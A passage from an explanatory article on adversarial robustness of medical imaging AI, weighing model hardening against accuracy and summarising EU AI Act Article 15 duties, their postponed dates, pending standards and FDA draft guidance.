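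But these frauds can harm patients too. A dishonest surgeon might operate on someone healthy, or an insurer might alter a scan to avoid paying for an operation the patient needs. If such attacks were common enough, hardening could prevent more harm to patients than it caused.

Using separate models could avoid part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. An insurer could harden the model that checks claims, while the hospital keeps the more accurate standard model for diagnosis. If the patient didn't have to wait for treatment, a mistake by the checking model would lead only to a review of the claim. This arrangement would not protect the diagnosis itself from attack.

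### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, in proportion to the risks. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and no maximum loss of clean accuracy.

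These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the later date covers high-risk AI in medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't automatically apply to a spam filter or malware detector.

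The requirements for medical devices may still change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt measures that can limit parts of the Act, including Article 15, where the safety law covering a product gives equal or better protection. The 2026 regulation also lets some systems satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

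Technical standards could eventually define an "appropriate level" more precisely. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the official standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers how companies manage quality. The others are still in development.

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists evasion through altered inputs among the threats manufacturers should consider. It doesn't set a numerical balance between clean and robust accuracy either, so manufacturers in both markets have to choose and justify their own.
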